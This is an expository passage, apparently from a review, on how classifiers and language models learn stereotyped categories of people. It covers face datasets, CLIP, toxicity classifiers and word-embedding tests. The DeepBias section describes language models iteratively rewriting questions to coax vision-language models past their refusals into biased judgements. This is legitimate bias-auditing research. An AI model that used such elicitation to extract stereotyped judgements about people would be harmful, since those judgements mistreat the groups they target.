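Waters and Honenberger (2024), in *AI Biases as Asymmetries*, apply Kelly's idea of symmetry to machine learning. They define a bias as a violation of a symmetry standard relevant in the context, and sort most of what people call AI bias into three types. *Error biases* are mismatches between a model and what it is supposed to represent. *Inequality biases* are differences in how a system treats individuals or data points from different groups. *Process biases* are departures from an ideal way of reasoning, such as the rules of logic or probability.

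The age program can show all of these biases. Suppose the programmer trained it on the library sample and an employer uses it in a town with 100 people under 55, of whom 85 are good with computers, and 100 people over 55, of whom 60 are. The program classifies 100 people as good with computers when 145 are, which is an error bias. It is right about 85 of the younger people but only 40 of the older ones, and it identifies every capable younger person but none of the 60 capable older people, which is an inequality bias. It also has a process bias, because it treats a vote of three to two the same as a vote of five to nothing, whereas an ideal reasoner would be less confident in the first case.

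On Johnson's account, the bias lies in the step from "over 55" to "bad with computers". The program takes that step whether or not anyone tests it, and would do so even in a town where it was nearly always right. The step from "under 55" to "good with computers" is also a social bias, though a flattering one. Even the program that classifies skis and snowboards is biased in Johnson's general sense, because it generalises. On Kelly's account, it is biased only if it departs systematically from some norm, for instance by misclassifying too many short skis as snowboards.

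Whether a program counts as biased also depends on the norm we apply. The reviewer argues that basing beliefs on misleading evidence isn't bias. People who once thought that the sun went round the earth were wrong, but they were following their evidence. By that standard the age program is not biased, since it follows its library sample faithfully, but it is clearly biased if the norm is truth. There is a good case for applying the more lenient norm to a person, because we want to know whether she thought responsibly. The case is less convincing for a program that an employer uses to find out who can use a computer, because an applicant who can use one has no reason to care how well the program generalised from the people in the library.

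One system can be biased by one of these measures and unbiased by another. *The Landscape of Bias* (Yang, 2025) similarly separates *epistemic bias*, a systematic departure from the truth, from *discriminatory bias*, a difference between groups in statistics such as error rates. Suppose that in a second town 85 of the 100 younger people are good with computers, but only 15 of the 100 older people are. The program now wrongly classes 15 younger people as capable and 15 older people as not capable. Its total of 100 capable people is correct, so it has no epistemic bias for the town as a whole. But it still has discriminatory bias, because it misses every capable older person and no capable younger one.

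Waters and Honenberger stress that none of these asymmetries is bad in itself. A hospital that gives more care to patients at higher risk treats people unequally for a good reason. Some inductive bias is unavoidable, but not every inductive bias is an improvement. Among the generalisations that fit a set of examples, at least one gets every new case wrong, and a learner that used it might do worse than one that gave no answer.

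A bias in Johnson's sense is therefore not enough to make a category prejudiced. Johnson accepts that a neutral account needs a further theory of which biases are bad, and norms like Kelly's can supply part of it. The working notion of a prejudiced category combines Johnson's account with a norm like Kelly's. It requires a route from a social group to how a system treats the group's members, and that route must fall short of what a fair survey of the group would support.

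### No hostility, no beliefs, no concepts

Allport took prejudice to involve thinking ill of others, which a classifier does not do. But several accounts of human prejudice do not require hostility. In Begby's example, Jonny can believe that boys are better at maths while wishing girls well. Johnson concedes that the comparison between human and machine bias could fail if researchers found that human biases are essentially emotional and that machines cannot have emotions.

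Scott's account of racist perception is harder to apply to software, because it requires a racist attitude. Software that had no such attitude behind it but reported guns in Black people's hands too often would be more like the projected illusion. A defender of Scott might call the software racist if racist attitudes had distorted its training labels, but could not if it had only been trained on too few photographs of Black people holding phones.

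A more serious objection is that the program has no beliefs. Johnson's reply relies on the colleague who can't explain why she helped Jan. If she is biased without believing anything bad about elderly people, the program doesn't need such a belief to be biased either. But the colleague does believe that Jan is elderly, and she ends up treating Jan as someone who needs help. Her bias connects one thought about Jan with another, and it isn't obvious that the program has any thoughts to connect.

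Johnson requires only that the input and output of a social bias have enough structure to attribute a property to an individual. They do not have to resemble sentences. Does the program attribute anything to Jan? Suppose a cheesemaker has twenty cheeses that have matured for 18, 21, 25 weeks and so on, the same numbers as before, with "mild" in place of "good" and "strong" in place of "bad". The program would store the same numbers and do the same arithmetic, and it would classify a 70-week cheese as strong. Nothing inside the computer makes the original program about elderly people rather than cheese.

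Johnson would answer that we should also look outside the computer. On the externalist view Johnson favours, what a state represents depends partly on its connections to the world around it. The numbers in the first program came from people's ages, and an employer uses the output to make decisions about people. That seems enough to make it a program about people. But then whether the program has a *social* bias depends on more than the program itself, and two identical copies can differ in this respect.

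The cheese example also works less well against a language model. Replacing "elderly person" with "cheese" in a prompt changes the model's representation, and probably its answer, because the two terms appeared in different contexts in its training text. Whether a network of such associations amounts to a concept is disputed. Johnson allows that a theory of meaning may eventually separate human from machine biases, and objects only to ruling out the comparison in advance.

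### The same verdict for different reasons

Even if a judge and a program can have the same bias in Johnson's sense, they may have little else in common. Johnson and the philosopher Gabriel Dupré make this point about software that scores defendants for recidivism risk, the risk that they will offend again. As Johnson summarises their argument, the software may attach the property "recidivism risk" to a person without reasoning in anything like the way a human judge does. For example, a judge might think a defendant is dangerous because he has a violent temper, while the software gives him a high score because he is 19 and has moved house three times. If the judge thinks the score confirms her view of his temper, she has misunderstood it.

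This objection, which comes partly from Johnson, limits what we can conclude from the functional account. If two systems share a bias, they move from the same group to the same trait, but we cannot infer from this that they will agree about unusual cases or that the same remedy will work on both.

Johnson illustrates the difference with the bias that men are dangerous. Some people may hold it because they assume that men share a hidden nature that makes them dangerous. Psychologists call this assumption essentialism, and it appears early in life. Taylor and colleagues (2009) told children aged five to ten about a baby boy who grew up on an island with only women and girls, or a baby girl who grew up with only men and boys. The children still tended to predict that the boy would like toy trucks and the girl would like tea sets. In other people, the bias may be a statistical link between looking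 male and being dangerous, without any theory about why.

Meeting gentle men ought to weaken the statistical link between men and danger. It may do little to change the assumption about men's nature, because that assumption allows a gentle man to have a dangerous nature that has not yet shown itself. Johnson suggests that argument works better against some essentialist biases, and practice with counter-examples works better against some statistical ones. The age program's bias is clearly statistical. Adding a few dozen examples of capable pensioners to its training data would change its output, whereas arguing with it would not.

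Yang raises a different doubt about the likeness between people and programs. Human bias fluctuates, whereas a nearest-neighbour program with fixed examples gives the same answer every time. Yang concludes that something besides the algorithm must affect people, making their bias weaker or stronger. This counts against nearest neighbours as a complete model of the human mind. It is a weaker objection to the functional account, which allows for many mechanisms, and a programmer could easily add random variation. The difference still matters in practice, because Ms O might admit Mary on a better day, while a fixed program would reject the same application however often she submitted it.

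### If only people can be prejudiced

These objections may persuade some readers to reserve the word "prejudice" for people. On that usage, we could not say that the age program looks down on older people, or that it is to blame for failing to notice the capable ones. An applicant could reasonably resent the employer for using the program, but resenting the program itself would make no more sense than resenting a badly marked ruler. Johnson allows that theories of moral responsibility may distinguish people from machines on this point.

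Most of the claims an engineer or a court would need do not depend on the word "prejudice". Whether or not the word applies, the program links being over 55 with being bad with computers, the link comes from an unrepresentative sample, and a fair sample would have led the program to treat capable older people better. Researchers could test each of these claims without settling whether the program has beliefs. The claims do not imply that anyone who built the program was prejudiced, and neither does the working notion of prejudice.

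Reserving the word "prejudice" for people makes it harder to describe where the fault lies. If a prejudiced person labelled the examples, we can say that the program passes on that person's prejudice. If the examples were collected one afternoon at the library and were unrepresentative by chance, no one involved need have been prejudiced. Yet the two programs could store the same ages and labels and reject the same applicants. Someone who reserves the word for people must then say that prejudice lies behind only the first program, and will need another word for the fault in the category that both programs share.

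## Do image classifiers learn stereotyped categories of people?

Testing accuracy on held-back examples cannot reveal that a category was learned from a poor sample, because the held-back examples have the same faults. In *One Label, One Billion Faces*, Khan and Fu (2021) instead trained the same network on several datasets that different teams had collected under the same racial labels, then compared the learned categories. Differences between them would show that at least some of the categories depend on whose photographs a team happened to find, or on who labelled them.

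### Four datasets, one set of labels

Researchers use the face datasets BFW, FairFace, RFW and LAOFIW to check whether software works equally well for different groups. All four have the labels Black, White, Asian and South Asian, or close equivalents. In most datasets of this kind, annotators chose the labels by looking at the photographs, without asking the people in them.

Khan and Fu cropped each photograph to the face, lined up the eyes, and trained one classifier, a 50-layer network called ResNet-50, on each dataset. They treated each classifier as an approximation of the rules its dataset's annotators had followed. Then they tested each one on held-back faces from its own dataset and on the other three datasets.

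Every classifier was less accurate on the other datasets than on the one it was trained on. The classifier trained on BFW scored 0.903 on its own dataset but averaged 0.722 on the others. The score fell from 0.930 to 0.808 for RFW, from 0.857 to 0.810 for FairFace, and from 0.809 to 0.765 for LAOFIW. All these scores are far above guessing, so the datasets clearly share some core rules, but they apply labels such as "White" somewhat differently. The drop for BFW probably overstates the difference. BFW has 20,000 photographs of only 800 people, and Khan and Fu held back a fifth of the photographs for testing rather than a fifth of the people. The classifier could therefore do well on its own dataset by recognising people whose photographs were in the training data.

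### High agreement as a warning sign

Accuracy here only means matching the annotators. To avoid treating anybody's labels as correct, Khan and Fu also measured how far the four classifiers agreed with one another, using Fleiss's kappa. This compares P, the average share of pairs of classifiers that give a face the same label, with E, the share we would expect by chance:

κ = (P − E) / (1 − E)

κ is 1 when the classifiers agree completely and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. Four classifiers form six pairs. If three of them output "Black" for a face and the fourth outputs "South Asian", three of the six pairs agree. Suppose 80% of pairs agree over a large set of faces, and the classifiers use all four labels equally often. Chance agreement is then 25%, and κ is (0.80 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25), or about 0.73.

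Averaged over the four datasets, κ was 0.78 for faces labelled Black, 0.73 for Asian, 0.645 for South Asian and 0.615 for White. Khan and Fu suspected that the high score for "Black" reflected a flaw in the category. They saw no reason in advance why Black people should be easier to identify than anyone else, so they proposed that all four datasets contain the same narrow range of Black faces and a wider range of White ones.

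To test this, they collected photographs by hand from eight ethnic groups, two for each label, choosing pairs that live far apart.

| Ethnic group | Region | Faces | Agreement (κ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | East Asia | 34 | 0.96 |
| Filipino | South-East Asia | 32 | 0.47 |
| Icelandic | Northern Europe | 27 | 0.94 |
| Sardinian | Southern Europe | 36 | 0.49 |
| Gambian | West Africa | 46 | 0.89 |
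| Ethiopian | East Africa | 49 | 0.58 |
| Bengali | Eastern South Asia | 47 | 0.70 |
| Balochi | Western South Asia | 27 | 0.35 |

If we put chance agreement at one in four, about 97% of the pairs agreed on the Korean faces and only about 51% on the Balochi ones. (One in four is an assumption, but a plausible one. If we worked out chance from the labels given to the Korean faces alone, which were presumably almost all "Asian", a single dissenting output would pull κ down to about zero.)

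Under every label, the classifiers agreed much more about one group than about the other. Khan and Fu take this as evidence that the categories rest partly on stereotypes. Most of the African diaspora in the United States descends from people in West or Central Africa, so a dataset drawn largely from American photographs may contain few East Africans. Four classifiers trained on such photographs will agree well about Gambians and about most of the Black faces in one another's datasets, but much less about Ethiopians, whom the label should cover if it refers to African origin.

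Khan and Fu acknowledge that some of the pattern has a more innocent explanation. Blond hair is uncommon outside northern Europe, so a classifier that associates it with "White" is using good evidence. They find it harder to explain this way why classifiers label the Filipino faces as Asian less consistently than the Korean ones.

The samples are also small, at 27 to 49 faces per group. A gap as large as 0.94 against 0.49 still deserves to be taken seriously, but the samples are too small to rank Filipinos against Sardinians. The photographs came from lists of public figures, such as politicians and sportspeople, and from festivals and travel photographers. If one group's pictures came mainly from festivals and another's from official portraits, differences in make-up and lighting could explain part of the gap.

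### Were the faces just unfamiliar?

The four classifiers might disagree about a face because their annotators followed different rules, or because none of them had been trained on similar faces, so each prediction was a guess. A few thousand photographs are a tiny sample of the billion or more people a racial label covers.

Khan and Fu tried to separate these explanations by splitting each dataset into three parts and training a new classifier on each part. If small samples caused the disagreement, three classifiers each trained on a third of the same dataset should disagree even more than the original four, but they agreed more. On the BFW faces, classifiers trained on thirds of the other datasets averaged a κ of 0.716, against 0.673 for the four trained on whole datasets. The averages were also 3% to 9% higher on the other three datasets. Khan and Fu conclude that the datasets embody conflicting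 rules.

LAOFIW is an exception. Classifiers trained on thirds of it agreed with each other less than the original four classifiers did on every dataset. On FairFace, for example, their κ was 0.485, compared with 0.549 for the original four. LAOFIW is the smallest of the four datasets, with 9,906 faces, so each third has only about 3,300. Below some point, the size of the training set does seem to affect agreement.

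The experiment shows that the dataset's size is not the main problem, but it does not rule out part of the rival explanation, that the dataset leaves some people out. If a dataset contains no Balochi faces, neither do its thirds. Three networks trained on those thirds, starting from the same pretrained weights, may well classify a Balochi man the same way, while a network trained on another dataset classifies him differently.

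The BFW and RFW datasets provide better evidence that the classifiers' disagreement is not just noise, because they have several photographs of each person. Khan and Fu pooled the four classifiers' outputs for each person, which gives 100 outputs for someone with 25 photographs, and calculated the share that went to the most common label. Under every label, some people had a high share and a substantial number had a low one. The disagreement was therefore concentrated on particular people rather than on occasional badly lit photographs.

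Conflicting rules call for new labels and missing faces call for new photographs, but the difference matters less for whether the category is prejudiced. A "Black" category that works for Gambians and fails for Ethiopians because the dataset left Ethiopians out rests on an unrepresentative picture of the group. The evidence best supports the conclusion that all four categories fit some ethnic groups much better than others. A stereotype that annotators held and passed on likely explains some of this, but that has not been established.

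### Darker-skinned women, philanthropists and the default person

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial products that classify faces by gender. Two standard face datasets consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people (79.6% and 86.2%), so they assembled a new one balanced by gender and skin type. The products misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women, but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Because the products used only two labels, every misclassified woman was labelled a man. A "woman" category formed mainly from lighter-skinned women would produce this result, though error rates alone cannot show what was in the companies' training data.

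Some of the problems with ImageNet, the dataset behind much of modern image recognition, began with its labels. Its creators took nouns from WordNet, a lexical database from the last century, collected pictures for each noun from search engines, and paid online workers to select the matches. The full dataset has 2,832 categories of people. In *Towards Fairer Datasets*, Yang, Qinami and colleagues (2019) asked 12 graduate students to flag any that were offensive or that might offend if misapplied, such as labels for religion or sexual orientation. The students flagged 1,593, and Yang and colleagues judged that only 158 of the remaining 1,239 could be recognised in a picture.

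The label "philanthropist" is hard to judge from a photograph. A worker asked to click on the philanthropists among twenty strangers can only choose the people who look like her idea of one. If she pictures an elderly white man in a good suit, the training images she selects will show such men, and a network that reproduces her choices will learn the same stereotype. ImageNet's categories of people had limited influence, however, because most research used a 1,000-category subset in which the only categories of people were scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player.

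CLIP, an early vision-language model from OpenAI, learned from 400 million web images and their captions instead of a fixed list of labels. In *Evidence for Hypodescent in Visual Semantic AI*, Wolfe, Banaji and Caliskan (2022) examined how CLIP labels people of mixed race. Hypodescent, or the "one-drop rule", is the practice of assigning such people to the less advantaged of their parents' groups. Psychologists had already found hypodescent in human observers by showing them faces blended by computer from two people of different races.

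Wolfe and colleagues ran the same kind of experiment on CLIP. They started with photographs of volunteers who had stated their own race and used an image generator to turn a Black, Asian or Latino face into a White face of the same gender in steps of 5%. They made 1,000 such series for each of six combinations of race and gender. At each step, they checked whether the picture was closer in CLIP to the text "a photo of a White person" or to the same text with the other group's name.

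At the halfway point, CLIP matched 89.1% of the Asian-White women with "Asian", 75.8% of the Latina-White women with "Latina", and 69.7% of the Black-White women with "Black". Among men, the effect was small for Black-White faces (53.8%) and absent for Asian-White (47.2%) and Latino-White (45.2%) faces. Human observers, by contrast, show a stronger effect for men.

The scores behind these outputs suggest that the effect arises because CLIP treats "White" much like a default. A picture's similarity to the "White" text hardly changed across a series, so the output depended almost entirely on how well the face matched the other group's label. Similarity to "White" also rose and fell with similarity to "person", with correlations of 0.60 to 0.82, compared with at most 0.40 for any other group. Wolfe and Caliskan (2022), in *Markedness in Visual Semantic AI*, found the same pattern when they had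 CLIP choose between "a photo of a person" and labels for race or ethnicity. It chose "person" for 47.9% of White people, but for 5.0% or less of Black, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Indian and Latino people.

This alone might only reflect how people write captions, since those who post photographs online seldom write "White man with dog". But Wolfe and colleagues also compared each face with lists of pleasant words, such as "love" and "peace", and unpleasant words, such as "filth" and "murder". In the Black-White series, the closer a face was to the label "Black", the more it tended to be associated with the unpleasant words over the pleasant ones (correlations of 0.48 for men and 0.41 for women). The correlation was reversed in the Asian-White series, so CLIP did not associate every departure from the default with unpleasant words. An association that singles out Black faces is much closer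 than a captioning habit to what people ordinarily mean by a stereotype.

The study tested only one model, and a face that is numerically halfway between two others in the image generator may not look halfway between them. The choice of labels also affected the results. When Wolfe and colleagues added "mixed race" as an option, CLIP on average matched the intermediate faces with that label rather than with "Black" or "White". Some of the apparent one-drop rule therefore came from the lack of a more suitable label. *Evaluating CLIP* (2021) calls such choices "class design" and lists them among the possible sources of social bias. Wolfe and colleagues also describe earlier tests in which CLIP was more likely to mislabel images of Black people as animals than images of any other group, an error that was possible only because the labels included animals.

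Later work went beyond race labels to character traits. *Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* (2024) used artificial faces whose features could be varied one at a time. It compared CLIP's representations of these faces with words for character traits, and found judgements that resembled people's. According to *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), which reviews that study, CLIP's judgements of Black women were unusually extreme across ages and expressions. Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues examined 43 CLIP models in *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI* and found evidence of human-like biases in first impressions of faces.

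### Models that decline to answer

Companies now train vision-language models not to make such judgements, so auditors have to work harder to elicit them. *DeepBias* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for this. Each item pairs an artificial portrait with a question that the model cannot answer from the picture. In one example, the police have stopped the person outside a supermarket, and the model must say whether he committed a crime. The possible answers are "yes", "no" and "cannot determine", and only the last counts as correct. The researchers asked the same question about portraits of people who differed in race, age or gender, keeping other details as constant as they could.

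Most models handle blunt questions of this kind well. Li and colleagues therefore trained one language model to write questions that would expose bias in five openly available vision-language models, and used another to revise the questions over three rounds based on the answers. One question was initially about whether the person in the picture has difficulty learning new technologies. By the last round, it was about whether a volunteer at a technology class would expect this person to need more help than the others. The finished benchmark has 55,204 items.

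Among 17 models not used to build the benchmark, GPT-5.5 scored 91.1%, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 91.0% and Gemini 3 Flash scored 90.7%. These three had scored between 94% and 97% on the original blunt questions. Gemini 3 Pro fell further, from 98.9% to 79.0%. Many smaller open models did worse, and Llama 3.2 (11B) scored 12.9%.

A low score does not by itself show a stereotype, because Li and colleagues count any "yes" or "no" as biased. A model that answered "no" for every face when asked whether the person committed a crime would score zero on such questions, and so would a model that answered "yes" for Black faces and "no" for White ones. Because the same question appears with several faces, the two could be told apart, but the published scores combine them. Llama 3.2 scored only 19.2% on the blunt questions, so it may just rarely decline to answer.

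Some of the rewritten questions also have a defensible answer. Someone may reasonably think a volunteer would expect an eighty-year-old woman to need help with an app, without expecting it themselves. Li and colleagues checked 500 candidates in each of the three categories by hand and accepted 95.2%, so they evidently did not see this as a common problem.

The same study ran several models on SB-Bench, an older test with real photographs. GPT-5.5 chose the cautious answer in 98.7% of the questions on race but 92.8% of those on age. The figures were 99.4% and 81.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 99.3% and 85.5% for Gemini 3 Flash. These models now seem to judge people by race very rarely, and by age somewhat more often.

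A model may refuse to apply a category it has learned. *Physiognomy Revisited* (Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh, 2026) found that models from OpenAI and Google consistently refused to say whether the person in a photograph was gay. The researchers then asked the companies' image models to alter 1,002 artificial faces to look gay or straight, specifying one of four races in each request. Google's model almost always complied, while OpenAI's refused 17% to 30% of the requests, depending on the source of the faces.

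If the models had not learned a stereotype of how gay people look, the two sets of pictures should have been impossible to tell apart. Datta and colleagues trained new classifiers on the pictures, and these separated "gay" from "straight" with 83% to 88% accuracy. The classifiers did no better than chance at separating two halves of the same set.

Datta and colleagues then showed the altered pictures to GPT and Gemini, without saying how they had altered them, and asked for a short character sketch. The sketches included jobs in fashion and theatre more often for the "gay" pictures, and sports such as soccer more often for the "straight" ones. This is close to classification, since the models were given a face and produced an occupation.

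However, the first step makes the result less surprising. A request to make someone "look gay" is hard to meet without using a stereotype, and the sketches may have reflected exaggerated pictures. The experiment is good evidence that the models have learned a stereotyped look, but weaker evidence that they apply it to ordinary photographs.

### The look of a criminal

Datta and colleagues got a similar result when they asked for pictures of people "with a criminal record". The models produced pictures for over 97% of the requests, and classifiers distinguished them from pictures of people "without a criminal record" 77% of the time for Google's model and 86% for OpenAI's.

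In *Automated Inference on Criminality using Face Images*, Wu and Zhang (2016) trained four classifiers to identify convicted criminals from photographs of 1,856 people, nearly half of whom had been convicted. The best classifier was 89.51% accurate. Wu and Zhang concluded that a computer can infer criminality from a face, and presented their method as free from the subjective judgements of human observers.

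But the label "criminal" was itself the result of human judgements by the police who suspected someone, the prosecutor who charged him and the court that convicted him. Stinson (2022) points out in *Fuck the Algorithm* that there is plenty of evidence of discrimination at each stage.

Suppose two districts each have 1,000 men, 100 of whom steal. The police patrol the first district heavily and secure 60 convictions there, but only 15 in the second. If men from the two districts tend to look different, a classifier trained on the convictions will associate the first district's looks with "criminal" four times as strongly, although the men steal at the same rate. Wu and Zhang controlled for race, gender, age and facial expression, which would remove the crudest differences of this kind, but not signs of poverty or poor health, which may also affect whom the police stop.

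The classifiers may not even have learned who gets convicted. *The Criminality From Face Illusion* (2020) argues that the high accuracies in this research, up to 97% in one case, come from badly designed experiments in which irrelevant features of the images correlated with the labels. If the convicts' pictures come from one source and everyone else's from another, a network can predict the labels by telling the sources apart, much as document classifiers learned the codes stamped on tobacco companies' papers.

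On either explanation, the category does not track conduct. If it tracks convictions by a biased justice system, it is prejudiced under the working notion, because it rests on an unrepresentative picture of the people that system targets. If it tracks only the source of the photograph, it represents no group, but it would still do harm if a police force trusted it.

### Should datasets have racial labels at all?

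If racial labels mean different things in different datasets, researchers could stop using them. Benthall and Haynes (2018), in *Racial categories in machine learning*, argue that race is a status institutions assign to people, not a stable property that a dataset could record. The US census counted people as "mulatto" in 1870, added "quadroon" in 1890, dropped both in 1900, restored "mulatto" in 1910, and by 1930 had settled on the one-drop rule, which CLIP's outputs resemble. In 1923, an American court denied citizenship to a man from Punjab because it considered him Caucasian but not white.

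According to Benthall and Haynes, a system that ignores race will reproduce existing inequalities, and nobody will measure them. But using racial labels, even to treat people more fairly, helps entrench a ranking that was unequal from the start. They propose replacing the labels with groups that an algorithm identifies from segregation in where people live and whom they know. Designers would then check that their systems treat these groups fairly.

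Hanna and colleagues (2019) take the opposing view in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*. According to Khan and Fu's summary, Hanna and colleagues hold that racial categories cannot be ignored, because people's beliefs about someone's race affect how they treat that person.

If a Black family lives in a mostly white suburb, an algorithm that groups people by neighbourhood and friendships might well group them with their white neighbours. But a letting agent who turns them away because of their race is going by their faces, so to detect his discrimination we need a record of how people like him would classify them. Detected segregation would be more useful for finding a district that lenders avoid, whatever its residents look like.

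Buolamwini and Gebru avoided racial labels in another way, by grouping faces using a dermatologists' scale of skin types. This suits a test of cameras and face software, for which skin tone may matter more than ancestry. It would be less useful in the case of the letting agent, who may also react to a name or an accent.

Researchers can keep using racial labels without assuming that each label represents everyone it names. Khan and Fu point out that a dataset can contain equal numbers of Black, White, Asian and South Asian faces and still leave out whole ethnic groups. A company could use such a dataset to show that its software makes equally few errors under all four labels, even though the software might not work for an Ethiopian customer.

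## Do text classifiers and language models learn stereotyped categories?

Software that moderates online discussion labels some comments "toxic" or "hateful". Comments often name a social group, and their wording can reveal which group the writer belongs to. A classifier may learn to treat either clue as a sign of abuse.

### Group names as evidence of abuse

*Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2018) examined toxicity classifiers trained on comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles. Early versions gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". The researchers traced the problem to the training data, in which the names of some groups appeared disproportionately often in toxic comments.

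Suppose a dataset has 1,000 comments, 100 of them toxic, and the word "gay" appears in 20 of the toxic comments and 5 of the others. A simple classifier starts with the odds that any comment is toxic, 100 to 900, and multiplies them by a factor for each word. The factor for "gay" is the share of toxic comments that contain it divided by the share of other comments that do, (20/100) / (5/900), which is 36. If "I", "am", "a" and "man" are equally common in both kinds of comment, they leave the odds unchanged. The odds that "I am a gay man" is toxic are then 36/9, or 4 to 1, a probability of 80%.

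Every label in this example could be correct, but the comments poorly represent how people use the word on a site where gay people talk about their lives. If the engineers added 75 harmless comments containing it, the probability would fall to 20%. A neural network can also use the rest of the sentence, but training does little to encourage this if the word alone nearly always predicts the label.

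Dialect can also affect how classifiers rate text. *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Atari and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2019 finding by Sap and colleagues that toxicity classifiers rated texts with features of African American English as more offensive than texts without them. African American English is a dialect associated with the descendants of enslaved people in the United States. A moderation system with this fault may remove a harmless greeting because of its writer's dialect, even if nobody has mentioned race.

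### The annotators' stereotypes

Stereotypes can also come from the labels. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues investigated whether annotators' stereotypes affect what they label as hate speech, and whether classifiers then make errors about the same groups. They used a social psychology theory that describes stereotypes mainly by warmth and competence. For example, Americans tend to stereotype elderly people as warm but not competent, and rich people as competent but not warm.

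In the first of three studies, 857 American adults rated the warmth and competence of a typical member of each of eight groups, including women, Muslims, immigrants and liberals. They then read 56 posts from the social network Gab, seven about each group, and marked the ones they thought attacked the group's dignity. The researchers had chosen posts on which trained annotators disagreed. For each extra point of competence that participants gave a group, on an eight-point scale, they marked 3% more posts about it as hateful, but their warmth ratings made no significant difference.

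The effect is small. Going from the bottom of the scale to the top would increase the number of posts marked by about 23%, so someone who marked three of the seven posts about a group she thought stupid might mark three or four about a group she thought clever. The study also does not establish that the stereotype caused the difference. A man's dislike of immigrants might lead him both to call them unintelligent and to overlook attacks on them.

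The second study used the Gab Hate Corpus, in which 18 trained research assistants had labelled 27,665 posts. Nobody had recorded these annotators' stereotypes, so the researchers estimated stereotypes from language using a word embedding. A word embedding gives each word a list of numbers, and words used in similar contexts have similar lists. The researchers measured how close each group's name was to 192 words about competence and 184 about warmth. The annotators disagreed more about posts that named groups low on either measure.

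However, the trained annotators labelled posts hateful more often when the group was stereotyped as less competent, the opposite of what the untrained participants did. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues suggest that trained annotators look out for the usual targets of hate. It may also be that Gab posts about those groups really were more hateful, but the researchers could not check this because their only labels came from the annotators.

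Finally, the researchers built a classifier on BERT, an early language model from Google, and trained it on the corpus 100 times, each time holding back a random fifth of the posts for testing. The share of harmless posts it wrongly flagged ranged from 3% for posts that mentioned "Buddhist" to 100% for posts that mentioned "bisexual". When a group's name was further from the words for warmth and competence, the classifier flagged more harmless posts about that group and also missed more hateful ones.

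Errors in both directions suggest that the learned category "hateful" is less reliable for these groups, not just that it counts any mention of them as hateful. Annotators' stereotypes could explain this, but so could the difficulty of judging the posts. If three people disagree about a post, the majority label depends partly on who read it, and such labels are hard for a classifier to learn from. All the links in the three studies are correlations. A stronger test would be to train the same classifier on labels from annotators with different stereotypes and compare the errors.

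### Measuring associations between words

*Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017) introduced the word-embedding association test, a method of measuring stereotypes in language. It is modelled on the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words by pressing one of two keys. Someone who sorts words faster when "flower" shares a key with "pleasant" than when it shares one with "unpleasant" is taken to associate flowers with pleasant things. People often show associations on the Implicit Association Test that they do not report when asked, although psychologists dispute what it measures.

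For word embeddings, the cosine of the angle between two words' lists of numbers replaces reaction time. It is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The test needs two sets of target words, X and Y, and two sets of attribute words, A and B. For each target word w, it computes the difference between two averages:

g(w) = mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B

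The effect size compares the two sets of target words:

effect size = (mean of g over X − mean of g over Y) / standard deviation of g over X and Y together

*Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) gives an example in which the targets are words for mathematics and the arts, and the attributes are male and female words. Here is a shortened version with invented similarities.

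| Target word | Mean cosine with "he", "man" | Mean cosine with "she", "woman" | g |
|---|---|---|---|
| algebra | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| geometry | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| poetry | 0.21 | 0.29 | −0.08 |
| sculpture | 0.19 | 0.23 | −0.04 |

The average of g is 0.08 for mathematics and −0.06 for the arts, a difference of 0.14. Dividing this difference by the standard deviation of the four values, about 0.084, gives an effect size of about 1.7, which means that mathematics is closer to the male words.

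To see whether chance could produce such a result, the test divides the same target words into two equal sets in every possible way and counts how often the difference is larger than the original one. Four words allow only six divisions, so even the most extreme result would occur by chance one time in six. Two sets of eight words allow 12,870 divisions, which makes an extreme result much stronger evidence against chance.

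Caliskan and colleagues applied the test to an embedding trained on text from the web, about 840 billion words according to Johnson. The embedding reproduced a range of associations already found in the human test. Female names were closer to family words and male names to career words. African American names were closer to unpleasant words than European American names were, and male terms were closer to science than to art. Nobody had labelled the text, so these associations came from the way people write.

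The test's effect size can be misleading. *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (2019) shows that with only one word in each target set, the effect size reaches its maximum however small the difference, because the standard deviation shrinks along with it. The score can also differ from zero for unbiased target words if some attribute words are much more common than others, and a researcher can steer the result by choosing the words. *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings* (2024) notes that the test can confirm a particular stereotype, but a low score cannot prove that there is none.

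A more basic objection is that a system can contain a stereotyped association between words without using it to make decisions about people. Caliskan and colleagues measured only associations, and a program that sorts job applications might make no use of the link between men and mathematics in its embedding. *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier studies that found little correlation between language models' bias scores and the behaviour of systems built on them. To find out whether a stereotype affects people, researchers have to examine the system's decisions about them.

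### Judging people by their dialect

*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) adapted the matched guise technique from sociolinguistics, in which people hear recordings in two languages or dialects and judge the speakers. One source of text was a set of 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into standard American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation begins "I am so happy".

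The researchers put each version into a prompt such as "a person who says … tends to be" and recorded the probability the model gave to various adjectives as the next word. If "lazy" has a 2% probability after the dialect version and 1% after the standard one, the model associates it more with speakers of the dialect. Because the two versions mean the same thing, only the dialect can explain the difference. Results were similar overall for another set of tweets, which were unpaired and so also differed in topic.

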